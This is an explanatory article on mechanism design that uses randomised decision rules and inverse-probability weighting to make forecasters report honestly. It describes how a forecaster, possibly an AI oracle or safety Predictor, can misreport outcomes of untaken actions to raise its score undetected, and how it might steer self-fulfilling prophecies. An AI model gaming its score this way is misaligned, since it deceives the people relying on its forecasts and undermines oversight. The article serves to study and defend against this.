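# Randomised decisions as a defence against manipulative forecasts

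## Why a forecaster may lie about actions that will not be taken

Randomised decision rules are a way to get honest advice from a forecaster whose advice helps decide what happens. They belong to mechanism design, the part of economics and computer science that studies how to arrange rewards so that self-interested parties reveal what they know. A decision-maker asks the forecaster what each available action would lead to, and promises to pay for accuracy. The decision-maker then picks an action at random instead of always taking the one that looks best. The better-looking actions can have most of the probability, but every action has some chance of being chosen.

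The lottery addresses a problem that arises when the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. Nobody can check the forecasts for the other actions, because those actions are never taken and so produce no outcomes. A forecaster who wants a high accuracy score can therefore sometimes get one by making a good action look worse than it is, so that the decision-maker rejects it. Researchers found this problem while studying betting markets meant to guide policy. It now also concerns people who hope to use powerful AI systems purely as sources of predictions.

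The *decision-maker* asks for forecasts and then chooses an action. The *forecaster* may be a human expert, a trader in a market or an AI system. For each action, it supplies a *conditional forecast*, which is a probability distribution over outcomes given that the decision-maker takes that action. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. An expert might report that solar would turn a profit with probability 2/3 and wind with probability 2/5. A *decision rule* is the function that turns such reports into a probability of taking each action. The obvious one, known as the *max rule*, puts all the probability on the action whose forecast the decision-maker likes best, which here is solar.

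### Paying for accuracy

A scoring rule turns a forecast and the outcome into a number, which may serve as a payment or a training signal. Here p is the distribution the forecaster reports, q is the one it believes, and S(p, i) is the score when outcome i occurs. The expected score is the average of S(p, i) over the outcomes, weighted by q. A rule is *proper* if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, p = q, and *strictly proper* if every dishonest report has a lower expected score. Strictness matters because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a rule that pays an expert five dollars whatever happens is proper but gives the expert no reason to be accurate.

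Two strictly proper scoring rules come up often. The logarithmic score is ln p(i), where p(i) is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome i that occurred. The quadratic score is 2p(i) − Σ p(j)², where the sum is over all outcomes j. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that the negative of the log score is the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models.

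For the quadratic score, one line of algebra shows why honesty is best. The expected score of reporting p while believing q is

2 Σ p(i)q(i) − Σ p(i)² = Σ q(i)² − Σ (p(i) − q(i))²

and the report p enters the right-hand side only through the last term, a penalty that is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. The log score has the same structure, with the penalty Σ q(i) ln(q(i)/p(i)) in place of the squared distance.

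The algebra holds q fixed, which is reasonable when forecasting tomorrow's rain. Early theorists stated this assumption explicitly. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, find it in a 1956 paper by McCarthy, which assumes that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". Once a forecast influences the choice of action, it also influences q, so the other term on the right, Σ q(i)², matters too. This term is what an honest forecaster expects to earn, and it grows as the distribution becomes more lopsided, from 1/2 for a fair coin to 1 for a certainty. Honest forecasters therefore earn more on predictable events, but in ordinary forecasting they can't exploit this because their forecasts don't affect q.

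### Two actions and one lie

Suppose action A leads to the good outcome with probability 1/2 and action B with probability 1/4, and the forecaster knows both figures. The decision-maker wants the good outcome, follows the max rule and pays the forecaster by the log score. The example comes from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, the computer scientists who first analysed the problem formally, in 2010. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) works through it.

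An honest forecaster reports 50% for A and 25% for B. The decision-maker takes A, and the forecaster's expected score is ½ ln(½) + ½ ln(½) = ln(½) = −0.693. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for A and 25% for B, B looks better and the decision-maker takes it. The forecast for B is exactly right, and its expected score is ¼ ln(¼) + ¾ ln(¾) = −0.562. The false 20% does not lower the score, because A is not taken and its forecast is never scored. The forecaster gains 0.131, and the decision-maker's chance of the good outcome falls from 50% to 25%.

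| Report for A | Report for B | Action taken | Expected log score | Chance of the good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | A | −0.693 | 50% |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | B | −0.562 | 25% |
| 50% (true) | 51% (false) | B | −0.703 | 25% |

The last row shows why the forecaster has to lie about A rather than B. Raising the forecast for B to 51% would also get the decision-maker to take B, but B's outcome would then be observed, and the exaggeration would give the forecaster a lower score than honest reporting.

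The forecaster favours B only because B's outcome is easier to predict. It has no stake in which action is taken. Such a stake would be a separate motive to lie. If B succeeded just 1% of the time, an accurate forecast for it would score −0.056 on average, and the incentive to lie would be even stronger.

A forecaster's preference for predictable actions is not always harmful. With two outcomes and a strictly proper score that treats them alike, an honest forecaster's expected score depends only on how far the probability of success is from 1/2. The forecaster therefore prefers the worse action exactly when the two actions' probabilities of success add up to less than one. In the example they add up to 3/4. If A had succeeded 90% of the time and B 60%, the better action would also have been the more predictable one, and the forecaster would have had no reason to steer the decision-maker away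 from it. The danger is thus greatest when every option is unlikely to succeed, which is also when a decision-maker most wants advice.

Checking the forecaster's record will not expose the lie. Boeken and colleagues separate two kinds of correctness. A conditional forecast is observationally correct if it is right about every action that has some chance of being taken, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the actions that have no chance. The dishonest report above is observationally correct. Over a thousand such decisions, B would succeed about a quarter of the time, as forecast, so an auditor comparing forecasts with results would find no errors.

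Here, a forecaster "lies" whenever its report differs from what it believes. For an AI system, Oesterheld and colleagues assume that one can ascribe beliefs to the model, and they count its reports as honest when they match those beliefs. The incentive to misreport is the same whether or not the forecaster intends to deceive.

### The same problem in a market

The idea of choosing actions by conditional forecasts came from markets. *Policy Markets*, a short note by Hanson dated 25 April 1996, proposed bets that are void unless some condition holds. People would bet on whether the United States goes to war, with all bets void if Clinton loses the election, and the price would estimate the probability of war if he wins. A second market, void if Clinton wins, would estimate the probability of war if he loses. Hanson developed the idea in a 1999 article under the name still used, *decision markets*.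 Each action has its own market, the prices guide the choice, and every market is void except the one for the action taken.

In a market run on a scoring rule, each trader who moves a price earns the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one, so traders profit by improving on the existing forecast. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the effect of this rule with a project manager who must hire one of two developers. The market forecasts give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. A trader believes the true chances are 70% and 80%.

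If the trader is honest, A's price rises to 70%, B's stays at 80%, and the manager hires B. A's market is then void, so the trader earns nothing for revealing information the other traders lacked. If the trader also pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A, and B's market is void along with the false trade in it. The trader then earns an expected profit of 0.02 on the quadratic score for improving A's price.

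Unlike the single forecaster, the trader here steers towards the less predictable developer. The single forecaster favours the action whose outcome is easiest to predict because it is paid for the overall accuracy of its forecast. A trader is paid only for correcting the market's forecast, so it favours the action about which the market is most wrong. In the solar and wind example from Chen and colleagues' 2014 article, the market starts at a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind, while the last expert to trade believes that solar's chance is 1/3. An honest report would send the company to wind and earn the expert nothing. By claiming that wind has no chance at all, the expert sends the company to solar, which the expert thinks is the worse investment, and expects to earn 2/9 from the company for correcting the solar forecast.

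Both examples involve a trader's final move. Someone who trades earlier must also guess how later traders will change the prices, and therefore the decision, before knowing which of their own forecasts will count. Most of the theory leaves out this complication and covers only whether each trade, taken alone, rewards honesty. Decision markets that use the max rule fail even this weaker test.

### What Othman and Sandholm proved

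Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that, under certain conditions, no scoring rule removes the temptation to lie if the decision-maker takes the action that looks best. As Hudson restates the theorem, no *symmetric* scoring rule for a single forecaster is quasi-strictly proper when the decision-maker uses the max rule.

Quasi-strict properness requires that every report with the highest expected score lead the decision-maker to the best action and be honest about that action. For the other actions, it requires only that honesty not lower the forecaster's expected score. The log score fails this requirement in the A/B example, because the report with the highest expected score leads to the wrong action. The theorem shows that every symmetric score fails it.

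In the preprint of the same work, Hudson (2024) describes symmetry as invariance to permutations of outcomes. For example, swapping the labels "good" and "bad" in both the forecast and the result leaves the payment unchanged. The formal definition also requires that relabelling the actions change nothing except how the decision-maker breaks ties. The log and quadratic scores are both symmetric.

Without the symmetry condition, a score can remove the incentive to lie. Let p be the reported probability of the good outcome, and let the score be 2p − p² if the good outcome occurs and −p² if it does not. An honest forecaster then expects a score of q², which rises with the chance of success, q. Action A is worth 1/4 to the forecaster and action B only 1/16, so the forecaster now prefers A, as the decision-maker does, and the max rule is safe. However, the decision-maker has had to build its own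 preferences into the score. That is trivial with two outcomes, one plainly better. Hudson insists on symmetry because it becomes very hard when a powerful AI system forecasts a wide range of consequences and someone must first say how good each of them would be.

Chen and colleagues report that Othman and Sandholm also showed that in a decision market with several traders and the max rule, no scoring rule, symmetric or not, makes every trade honest. In the example of the two developers, the trader who gets A hired still expects a profit of 0.01 under the lopsided score, and the honest trader still expects nothing.

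Chen and colleagues also extended the result beyond the max rule. They proved that no score can achieve full strict properness, meaning honesty about every action, if the decision rule ever gives some action a probability of zero. Suppose two forecasters disagree only about an action that has no chance of being chosen. Any given report earns both the same expected payment, so no score can make each of them strictly prefer to report its own belief. Full strict properness is possible if the decision rule has *full support*, meaning that it gives every action a probability above zero whatever the reports, and the score takes those probabilities into account.

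### From decision markets to AI systems that only predict

AI safety researchers came to conditional forecasts by a different route, through a long-standing proposal to make advanced AI less dangerous by building *oracles*, systems that answer questions about the world and do not pursue goals in it. People act on what an oracle tells them, so a published prediction can change the outcome it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rorke raised this worry about oracles in 2017, and Perdomo and colleagues named the general phenomenon *performative prediction* in 2020. It complicates the use of a strictly proper score to train an oracle, which otherwise seems a natural training objective because it rewards only honest belief.

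Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability of a bank run. Readers rely partly on that figure when deciding whether to withdraw their money. In the paper's stylised model, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are *fixed points*, meaning that each matches the probability it brings about. An honest system could publish any of them. Under the log score, 10% and 90% do equally well and 60% does worse, but a system that maximises this score would instead publish about 97%, by the model's formula. That forecast leads to a run with a probability of about 94%, so it is inaccurate and also makes a run nearly certain. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper score, there are situations with only one fixed point in which a different forecast scores best.

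Later work on predictive AI treats this as a central difficulty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) lists self-fulfilling prophecies among the major challenges and concludes that even aiming for predictive accuracy is unsafe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI", concedes that a purely predictive system could in effect choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to supply. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) addresses this by having the system return a set of estimates, so that it does not choose a single answer.

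In the laboratory, people do shift their behaviour towards predictions. In one study in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 participants played the same choice task for five rounds against an AI system whose prediction policy never changed. Its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants' behaviour changed. The system was not optimising a score, so the experiment is evidence of how people respond to forecasts, but not of how a scored forecaster would behave.

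Sometimes no forecast is correct. In a simplified pandemic example from Boeken and colleagues, the government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always works. A high forecast therefore leads to few infections and a low one to many, so every forecast is wrong. Asking for conditional forecasts solves this problem, because "many infections without distancing, few with it" remains correct after publication.

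A forecast changes the outcome through the response to it. If the forecaster conditions the forecast on a given response, the forecast can no longer change the outcome in this way, and there is again a fixed truth to report. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action it is conditioned on. For example, conditioning on the government's decision is not enough if the public reads the forecast and stays at home without waiting for the government.

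Conditional forecasts restore a correct answer, but they do not by themselves give the forecaster a reason to report it. Othman and Sandholm found this incentive problem, and Hudson illustrates it with a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Under plain forecasts, a prediction of exactly 70% scores best, because it is the closest figure to the true 90% that does not trigger the care. If the hospital instead uses conditional forecasts and picks whichever option shows the lower risk, the forecaster does best by truthfully reporting 90% without extra care and falsely reporting a higher risk with it. The hospital then withholds the care, which benefits the forecaster because a death rate of 90% is easier to predict than one of 20%. Under either system, these patients go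 without extra care and 90% of them die.

Organisations are beginning to put questions of this form to real systems. Hanson writes in *My Best Idea* (2026) that trials of decision markets have started only in the last few years. He had long ago proposed a market on whether a company should dismiss its chief executive, and FutureSearch's *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later* puts that question to AI forecasters. They estimate the company's earnings per share three years ahead, once assuming the chief executive is dismissed and once assuming the status quo. Only one of the two estimates for each company can be checked against actual earnings.

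### Telling whether an arrangement is exposed

Four questions help to tell whether a given way of taking advice has this weakness.

1. Do the forecasts help to determine which action the decision-maker takes?
2. Does only the action taken produce an outcome against which anyone can check them?
3. Does the forecaster's pay, training or continued use depend on that check?
4. Can a report cut some action's chance to zero, or does the score ignore the chance that each action had?

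If the answer to all four questions is yes, a forecaster may be able to gain by lying, unless the scoring removes the gain. The lopsided score above does that for a lone forecaster by giving a higher score when the better action is taken. Hudson shows that a zero-sum contest for accuracy between two or more forecasters can do it too, because a switch to a more predictable action raises the rivals' scores as much as the forecaster's own. If the answer to the fourth question is no, honesty is attainable, provided that the score weights correctly for each action's chance of being taken. If the answer to any of the first three is no, this particular incentive to lie disappears. For a weather service, the answer to the first question is no. For an investor's adviser, the answer to the second is no if the forecasts concern share prices that everyone can look up afterwards, including those of the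 shares the investor did not buy.

*AI Safety* (2026) describes an oversight arrangement built on Scientist AI. An AI agent might propose deploying a software patch. A separate Predictor then forecasts the likely consequences, and a deployment layer allows the patch only if the forecasts meet preset safety thresholds. A sufficiently pessimistic forecast is certain to block the patch, and a blocked patch has no outcome against which to check the forecast. The arrangement therefore depends on how the developers train and select the Predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) requires consequence-invariant training, which forbids any feedback from the real-world effects of the Predictor's outputs. This also rules out choosing among saved versions of the model by the errors they made after deployment. Developers could easily make that mistake, since picking the version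 with the best record in use is ordinarily good engineering. Here, though, the record would cover only the patches that were deployed, so a version whose forecasts blocked every patch with hard-to-predict effects could easily have the best record.

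## Building a rule that makes honesty pay

Once every action has some chance of being taken, the decision-maker can remove the incentive to lie by dividing the forecaster's score by the probability of the action that the lottery picks. This is called *inverse-probability weighting*, and it gives more weight to forecasts that the decision-maker was unlikely to check.

In *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, Chen and Kash (2011) worked out which scores keep a single forecaster honest under any given decision rule, randomised or not. They left open whether a randomised rule could keep forecasters honest in a decision market. Later that year, Chen and colleagues showed that it could, in the paper with the example of the two developers.

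### The procedure

1. List the available actions and the outcomes that matter.
2. Collect a conditional forecast for every action.
3. Apply a decision rule with full support to the forecasts, so that every action gets a probability above zero. The better-looking actions can get most of it.
4. Draw one action at random with those probabilities, and take it.
5. Observe the outcome.
6. Work out the ordinary strictly proper score of the forecast for that action, divide it by the probability with which the lottery picked the action, and pay the forecaster the result.

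Write p(a) for the reported forecast for action a, and r(a) for the probability that the lottery gives to a. If the decision-maker draws a and outcome i occurs, the payment is

S(p(a), i) / r(a)

This is an example of a *decision scoring rule*, which may depend on the action taken and its probability as well as on the forecast and the outcome, the only two things an ordinary scoring rule uses. In a market, traders take turns at step 2. Each trader's usual payment is the change in score, and the decision-maker divides it by r(a), where r comes from the final forecasts.

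Take the earlier example, in which action A leads to the good outcome with probability 1/2 and action B with probability 1/4. Suppose the decision-maker gives 90% to the action with the better forecast and 10% to the other, and uses the log score. An honest forecaster then faces these possibilities:

| Action drawn | Outcome | Chance | Log score | Payment after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | good | 45% | −0.693 | −0.770 |
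| A | bad | 45% | −0.693 | −0.770 |
| B | good | 2.5% | −1.386 | −13.863 |
| B | bad | 7.5% | −0.288 | −2.877 |

The payments are negative because log scores are negative, but the decision-maker can add a fixed fee to all of them without changing any incentive. The forecast for B is scored only one time in ten, but its score is then multiplied by ten, which affects the budget.

### Why the probabilities cancel

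Let q(a, i) be the probability that the forecaster gives in its own mind to outcome i if the decision-maker takes action a. To find the expected payment, multiply each possible payment by its chance and add up, over the actions a and the outcomes i:

Σ Σ r(a) × q(a, i) × S(p(a), i) / r(a) = Σ Σ q(a, i) × S(p(a), i)

Each r(a) appears once as the chance of taking the action and once as the divisor, so it cancels, leaving the sum of the ordinary expected scores for all the actions. The forecaster's expected score is therefore the same as if the decision-maker could take every action and check every forecast. Since S is strictly proper, the term for action a is highest only when p(a) equals the forecaster's belief about a. The forecaster therefore maximises its expected score only by reporting honestly about every action.

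By misreporting, the forecaster can still raise the probability that the lottery picks B from 10% to 90%. But r does not appear on the right-hand side, so changing the lottery's probabilities does not raise the expected payment, and the false forecast lowers it. In the example, an honest forecaster expects −0.693 for A plus −0.562 for B, or −1.255 in total, whichever action the lottery favours.

In their 2014 article, Chen and colleagues compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded than others, students will concentrate on those. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and dividing the mark on the graded question by its chance of being chosen. A student's expected grade is then the same as if the assistant had graded the whole exam.

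The calculation assumes that the forecaster cares only about its average payment (economists call this risk neutrality) and not about which action the decision-maker takes. It also assumes that the forecaster already has its beliefs and does not have to spend anything to form them. As with any conditional forecast, the reports must affect the outcome only through the choice of action.

### Randomising is not enough by itself

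A lottery alone may not deter lying. A forecaster who lies about A runs some risk that the decision-maker will take A and expose the lie, but this risk can be too small to matter. This happens in the A/B example if the decision-maker keeps the 90/10 rule but pays the plain log score, without dividing it by the probability of the action taken.

An honest forecaster then expects a score of 0.9 × (−0.693) + 0.1 × (−0.562) = −0.680. Suppose it instead reports A at just below 25% and B at its true 25%. The decision-maker now chooses B with 90% probability. The forecast for B is accurate and scores −0.562 on average, while the false forecast for A scores −0.837 on average but is scored only one time in ten. The expected score is −0.590, which is 0.090 better than honesty. The decision-maker's chance of the good outcome falls from 47.5% to 27.5%.

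The gain of 0.090 has two parts. The forecaster loses 0.144 on average from the false forecast if the decision-maker takes A, which has a 10% chance, so the expected loss is 0.014. The lie also moves 80 percentage points of probability from A to the more predictable B. The forecaster expects 0.131 more from an honest forecast about B than from one about A, so this move adds 0.105. Weighting removes both distortions, so the forecaster expects to lose the full 0.144 and gain nothing from the move.

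| Report for A | Report for B | Chance of taking A | Expected score, unweighted | Expected score, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | 90% | −0.680 | −1.255 |
| just below 25% | 25% (true) | 10% | −0.590 | −1.399 |
| just below 27.5% | 27.5% | 10% | −0.588 | −1.370 |

The last row shows the forecaster's best lie when the score is unweighted. It reports almost the same figure for both actions, with B very slightly higher. The figure is 27.5% because that is the overall chance of success once the lottery favours B, so it is the best single forecast to cover both actions. A decision-maker who sees this report learns almost nothing about how the actions differ, and is wrongly told that B is slightly better.

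Raising the floor, the smallest probability that the rule gives to any action, reduces the problem without curing it. Suppose there are two actions with chances of success a and b, where a is the larger, and the floor is f. Under the quadratic score, reporting the better action at just below b changes the forecaster's expected score by

2(a − b) × [(1 − 2f)(1 − a − b) − f(a − b)]

The first term in the square brackets comes from moving the lottery towards the more predictable action, and the second is the expected penalty for the false forecast. Suppose b is below one half and a is slightly larger. As a approaches b, the second term shrinks to zero while the first stays positive for any floor below one half. So for every such floor, there are beliefs at which the forecaster gains by lying, because the penalty for a small misreport grows with the square of its size, while the benefit of switching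 the lottery grows in proportion to the gap between the two actions.

The log score behaves in the same way. A floor of 40% is enough to keep the forecaster honest in the A/B example. But if A's true chance of success were 30% instead of 50%, an honest report would score −0.591 and reporting A at just below 25% would score −0.584. This lie does much less damage, lowering the decision-maker's chance of success by only one percentage point. A high floor without weighting therefore limits the harm from a profitable lie, but the forecasts are still false, and the decision-maker often takes the worse action.

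With two actions, the temptation to misreport disappears entirely only when the floor reaches one half, which makes the lottery a coin toss that ignores the forecasts. Chen and colleagues point out more generally that an ordinary strictly proper score is enough whenever the decision rule is constant. For example, a 90/10 lottery that favours A whatever anyone reports needs no weighting to keep forecasters honest, provided each action's probability stays fixed. Weighting is needed because the decision-maker wants to use the forecasts to choose an action.

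### Why every action needs a chance

The cancellation fails if some r(a) is zero, because the decision-maker can't divide by zero and never sees the outcome of that action. As noted earlier, no other score can avoid this. Chen and colleagues prove this for markets as follows.

Suppose that at some final set of forecasts the decision rule gives action k zero probability, and that two traders, Q and Q′, have the same beliefs about every action except k. To find the expected payment from a report X, a trader multiplies each action's probability by the payment X can expect if that action is taken, then adds the results. Q and Q′ get the same result for every action other than k because they share the same beliefs about it, and they both get zero for k because its probability is zero. They therefore expect the same total payment from X.

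This holds for every X, so any report that is best for one trader is also best for the other. Strict honesty would require Q to be the only best report for the first trader and Q′ to be the only best report for the second, which can't both be true. The proof holds however the score depends on the report, the lottery, the action and the outcome.

The theorem concerns strict honesty about every action, but a decision-maker may be content with honest forecasts for only the actions it is prepared to take. Chen and Kash show that this is possible with a single forecaster under some rules that exclude actions in advance, such as a rule that considers only actions 1 and 3. Hudson finds that with several competing forecasters, the decision-maker can limit the lottery to the actions it would be willing to randomise over if it knew the truth, and the forecasters still have a strict incentive to be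 honest about those actions. Neither result guarantees honest forecasts for the excluded actions.

### The full set of scores that work

Dividing an ordinary score by the probability is the simplest construction, but others also work. Theorists describe all the scores that work using convex functions, whose graphs curve upwards like a bowl. A similar result was already known for ordinary scoring rules, and Gneiting and Raftery gave the standard statement of it in 2007.

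*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) explains why convexity appears throughout the theory of honest reporting. For any fixed report, the expected payment is an average weighted by the forecaster's beliefs, so plotting it against those beliefs gives a straight line, or a flat plane when there are more probabilities involved. If honesty is always best, an honest forecaster's expected payment at any belief is the height of the highest plane there. These heights form the upper edge of the collection of planes, which is always a convex surface.

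For decisions, the relevant belief is a whole table of probabilities, with a row for each action and a column for each outcome. Let P be the reported table and let G be a strictly convex function of such tables, meaning that its surface has no flat stretches. At P there is a plane that touches the surface from below. Write T(a, i) for the slope of this plane in the direction of the entry for action a and outcome i. Chen and colleagues proved in 2014 that a decision rule and a score together make honesty strictly best, whatever the final lottery turns out to be, if and only if the rule has full support and the payment has the form

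c(P) + T(a, i) / r(a)

for some such G. Here c(P) is G(P) minus the sum of T × P over every entry in the table. This part of the payment depends on the report but not on the draw or the outcome.

Suppose the forecaster's true belief is the table Q. The decision-maker observes the entry for action a and outcome i with probability r(a) × Q(a, i), so dividing by r(a) makes the expected value of the second part equal to the sum of T × Q. The expected payment is G(P) plus the sum of T × (Q − P), which is the height at Q of the plane that touches the surface at P. A strictly convex surface lies above each touching plane except at the point of contact. The forecaster therefore expects G(Q) from reporting Q and less from any other report. The theorem's other half follows from the argument about the highest plane. Any score that makes honesty strictly best defines such a surface, and its payments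 give the surface's slopes.

The decision-maker may choose any bowl-shaped function to represent an honest forecaster's expected earnings. That function determines how much to pay for each possible observation. Because the decision-maker sees only one row of the table, it must divide the payment for that row by the probability of seeing it.

Different payments can satisfy the theorem with the same G. For the quadratic score, G is the sum of the squares of all the entries in the table, which is 1.125 for the true beliefs in the A/B example. The table below shows what an honest forecaster would receive under the 90/10 rule from three scores with this G. The first divides the whole quadratic score by r(a). The second, from Chen and colleagues' 2011 characterisation, spreads the part of the score that does not depend on the outcome evenly over the actions before dividing. The third follows the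 2014 formula and leaves that part undivided.

| Draw and outcome | Chance | Whole score divided | 2011 form | 2014 form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, good or bad | 90% | 0.556 | 0.486 | −0.014 |
| B, good | 2.5% | −1.250 | −0.625 | 3.875 |
| B, bad | 7.5% | 8.750 | 9.375 | 13.875 |
| Expected payment | | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 |

A forecaster who cares only about the average payment has no reason to prefer one column to another, and does best by reporting honestly in all three. The columns differ in how the payments are spread.

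The result for a single forecaster, which Chen and Kash proved in 2011, also provides a test for any decision rule and score. An honest forecaster's expected score, plotted against every possible belief, must form a convex surface. If it doesn't, some forecaster will gain by lying. The unweighted 90/10 lottery fails this test. This can be seen when both actions have the same chance of success, somewhere below one half. If one action's chance rises slightly and the other's falls by the same amount, the lottery puts most of its weight on the action whose chance rose. That action's outcome is now harder to predict because its chance is closer to one half, so an honest forecaster's expected score falls. The score also falls if the two actions swap roles, so the surface has a ridge along the line where the actions tie, which a convex surface cannot have.

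With the lopsided score from the previous section, which gives a higher reward when the chance of success is higher, the line of ties is a valley instead. The unweighted lottery then passes the test, and a lone forecaster has a strict incentive to be honest about both actions. So inverse-probability weighting is not the only way to achieve this. But the alternative again requires the decision-maker to build its own preferences into the score, whereas weighting works with any strictly proper score and any decision rule with full support.

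### What changes with a single forecaster

The proof that every action needs some chance of being chosen treated the final lottery as fixed while the two traders considered their reports. A lone forecaster's report determines the lottery, so one report might rule out an action that another would allow. The requirement may therefore have a narrow exception when there is only one forecaster.

Chen and Kash give an example with two outcomes, good and bad. The decision-maker chooses each action with a probability proportional to its reported chance of success, so reports of 50% and 25% give probabilities of two thirds and one third. If the good outcome occurs, the forecaster receives twice the sum of the reported chances minus the sum of their squares. If the bad outcome occurs, it receives minus the sum of the squares. Together, the lottery and the payments give a lone forecaster a strict incentive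 to report honestly on every action. However, the decision-maker never chooses an action that the forecaster reports as certain to fail if any other action has a reported chance above zero.

The impossibility proof does not apply to the example because only one forecast about an action, certain failure, can exclude it. Suppose two different forecasts about action k both excluded it, with the forecasts for the other actions unchanged. Two forecasters, one believing each forecast, would expect the same payment from any given report that excluded k. Strict honesty would then require the first forecaster's honest report to have both a higher and a lower expected payment than the second's.

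The characterisation shows which forecasts allow a rule to exclude an action. If the rule gives an action zero probability, all the slopes T for that action must be zero. The payment for the forecast then does not depend on the action's outcome, so the decision-maker can pay it without observing that outcome. In Chen and Kash's example, a forecast of certain failure meets this condition. With the symmetric quadratic or log score, only a forecast of exactly 50% does, and a decision-maker would hardly want to exclude an action because of such a forecast.

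Chen and colleagues prove that such reports are rare in the sense of being *nowhere dense* among all possible reports. Roughly, any report that rules out an action has others arbitrarily close to it that leave every action possible. For example, a forecaster who changes "certain to fail" to a one-in-a-million chance of success puts the action back in the lottery. Chen and colleagues think this exception is unlikely to be useful in practice.

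### What changes in a market

The pair that works for Chen and Kash's lone forecaster fails in a market. Suppose the market puts the two actions' chances of success at 80% and 70%. A trader who agrees with both figures ought to leave them alone, but Chen and Kash show that if this trader expects to be the last, the best move is to change both to 75%. The formula gives an expected profit of 0.005 for doing so. The next trader with the same beliefs would leave the forecasts at 75%, so trading has replaced the right forecasts with figures that do not distinguish between the actions.

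The fault lies in how the market scores the old forecast. The rule's probabilities don't appear in the score because they cancel against each forecast's own figures. The old forecast is scored as if it had set the lottery, although the new one did, and a trader can exploit the difference by changing the lottery. Scoring both forecasts with the probability the decision-maker actually used to draw the action fixes this. With that change and the same G, moving the market from 80% and 70% to 75% and 75% has an expected loss of 0.005.

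A market thus has to meet a stricter condition than a lone forecaster's score. The expected score of each forecast must not depend on the final lottery, because the trader who made it may be able to influence that lottery directly or through later traders. Chen and colleagues show that imposing this condition loses no generality, because any market that makes each trade strictly honest gives traders the same expected earnings as some market that satisfies it.

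In the example of the two developers, the trader no longer has to lower B's price to profit from knowing more about A. With weighting, correcting A's price from 60% to 70% earns the trader an expected 0.02 on the quadratic score, however likely the manager is to hire A. If the manager has a 10% chance of hiring A, the trader gets 0.2 on average when that happens and nothing when the manager hires B. Pushing B's price from 80% to below 70%, as the earlier manipulation required, would now lose the trader more than the 0.02 gained from correcting A's price.

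A trader can expect to earn the same as someone making the same trades in a set of separate prediction markets, one for each action, where every market pays out. Chen and colleagues prove that every strictly honest decision market with a differentiable score has an equivalent set of prediction markets. The guarantee of honesty is no stronger than in an ordinary prediction market. A trader who trades more than once may still gain by misleading others first and correcting their mistakes later.

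It is less clear whether such a market will combine everything its traders know. Theorists have shown that ordinary prediction markets do so under certain conditions, even when traders plan ahead. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, state that these findings also apply to weighted decision markets. Chen and colleagues had earlier extended them only to cases in which a trader's information about one action reveals nothing about the others, and left the remaining cases open. Those cases must be common, since someone who learns that a firm's main market is about to shrink, for example, has learned something about its prospects under every possible chief executive.

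Wang and Pfeiffer also turn the weighted score into a market where traders buy and sell securities, each tied to one action and one outcome. A security pays one dollar divided by the action's probability if the decision-maker takes that action and the outcome occurs, and nothing otherwise. Suppose action B has a 10% chance of being taken and a 25% chance of success if taken. A security on B's success pays ten dollars if the decision-maker draws B and B succeeds, which has a probability of 2.5%, so it is worth 25 cents. The price therefore still equals the conditional forecast. In Hanson's original design, buyers got their money back if the decision-maker chose a different action. Here they get no refund, but the larger payout makes up for it. Wang and Pfeiffer prove that, among payouts that are the same for all traders, only this one matches the weighted score's expected earnings for every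 possible trade.

### What forecasters need to know about the rule

Because the probabilities cancel whatever they are, forecasters don't need to know them. This matters in a market, where the lottery depends on the final forecasts and only the last trader could work it out. Without weighting, a trader would have to guess the final lottery to know what any forecast was worth. With weighting, Wang and Pfeiffer conclude, traders need only trust that the rule has full support.

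Chen and colleagues conclude that the decision-maker does not have to fix a decision rule in advance. It can read the final forecasts, choose any lottery that gives every action some chance, draw an action, and use that action's probability to compute the payments. A company that planned to give its preferred investment a 90% chance can lower this to 70% after seeing a surprising forecast. Forecasters who trusted it to include every option would still have had no reason to report differently. The payments must use the probabilities from which the company actually drew, because if it announces one lottery and draws from another, the probabilities in the draw and in the payments no longer cancel.

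## Setting the probabilities and counting the cost

Inverse-probability weighting keeps forecasters honest at any floor above zero, so the decision-maker has to choose the floor by weighing bad decisions against financial risk. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, give the example of a company choosing which of two product lines to manufacture. If it decides by lottery, it will sometimes manufacture the line its experts expect to do worse. Giving that line a smaller probability makes this rarer, but also makes the payments to the experts more erratic and raises the largest possible payment.

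### The loss from taking worse actions

Let u(a) be the value that the decision-maker expects from action a, and u* the value of the best action. The lottery's expected loss is

Σ r(a) × (u* − u(a))

where r(a) is again the probability of taking a. The difference in brackets is the action's shortfall, which is zero for the best action.

The loss is often small. In the A/B example, B's chance of the good outcome is 0.25 lower than A's, so a 10% floor has an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. The forecaster's lie under the max rule caused a loss ten times as large.

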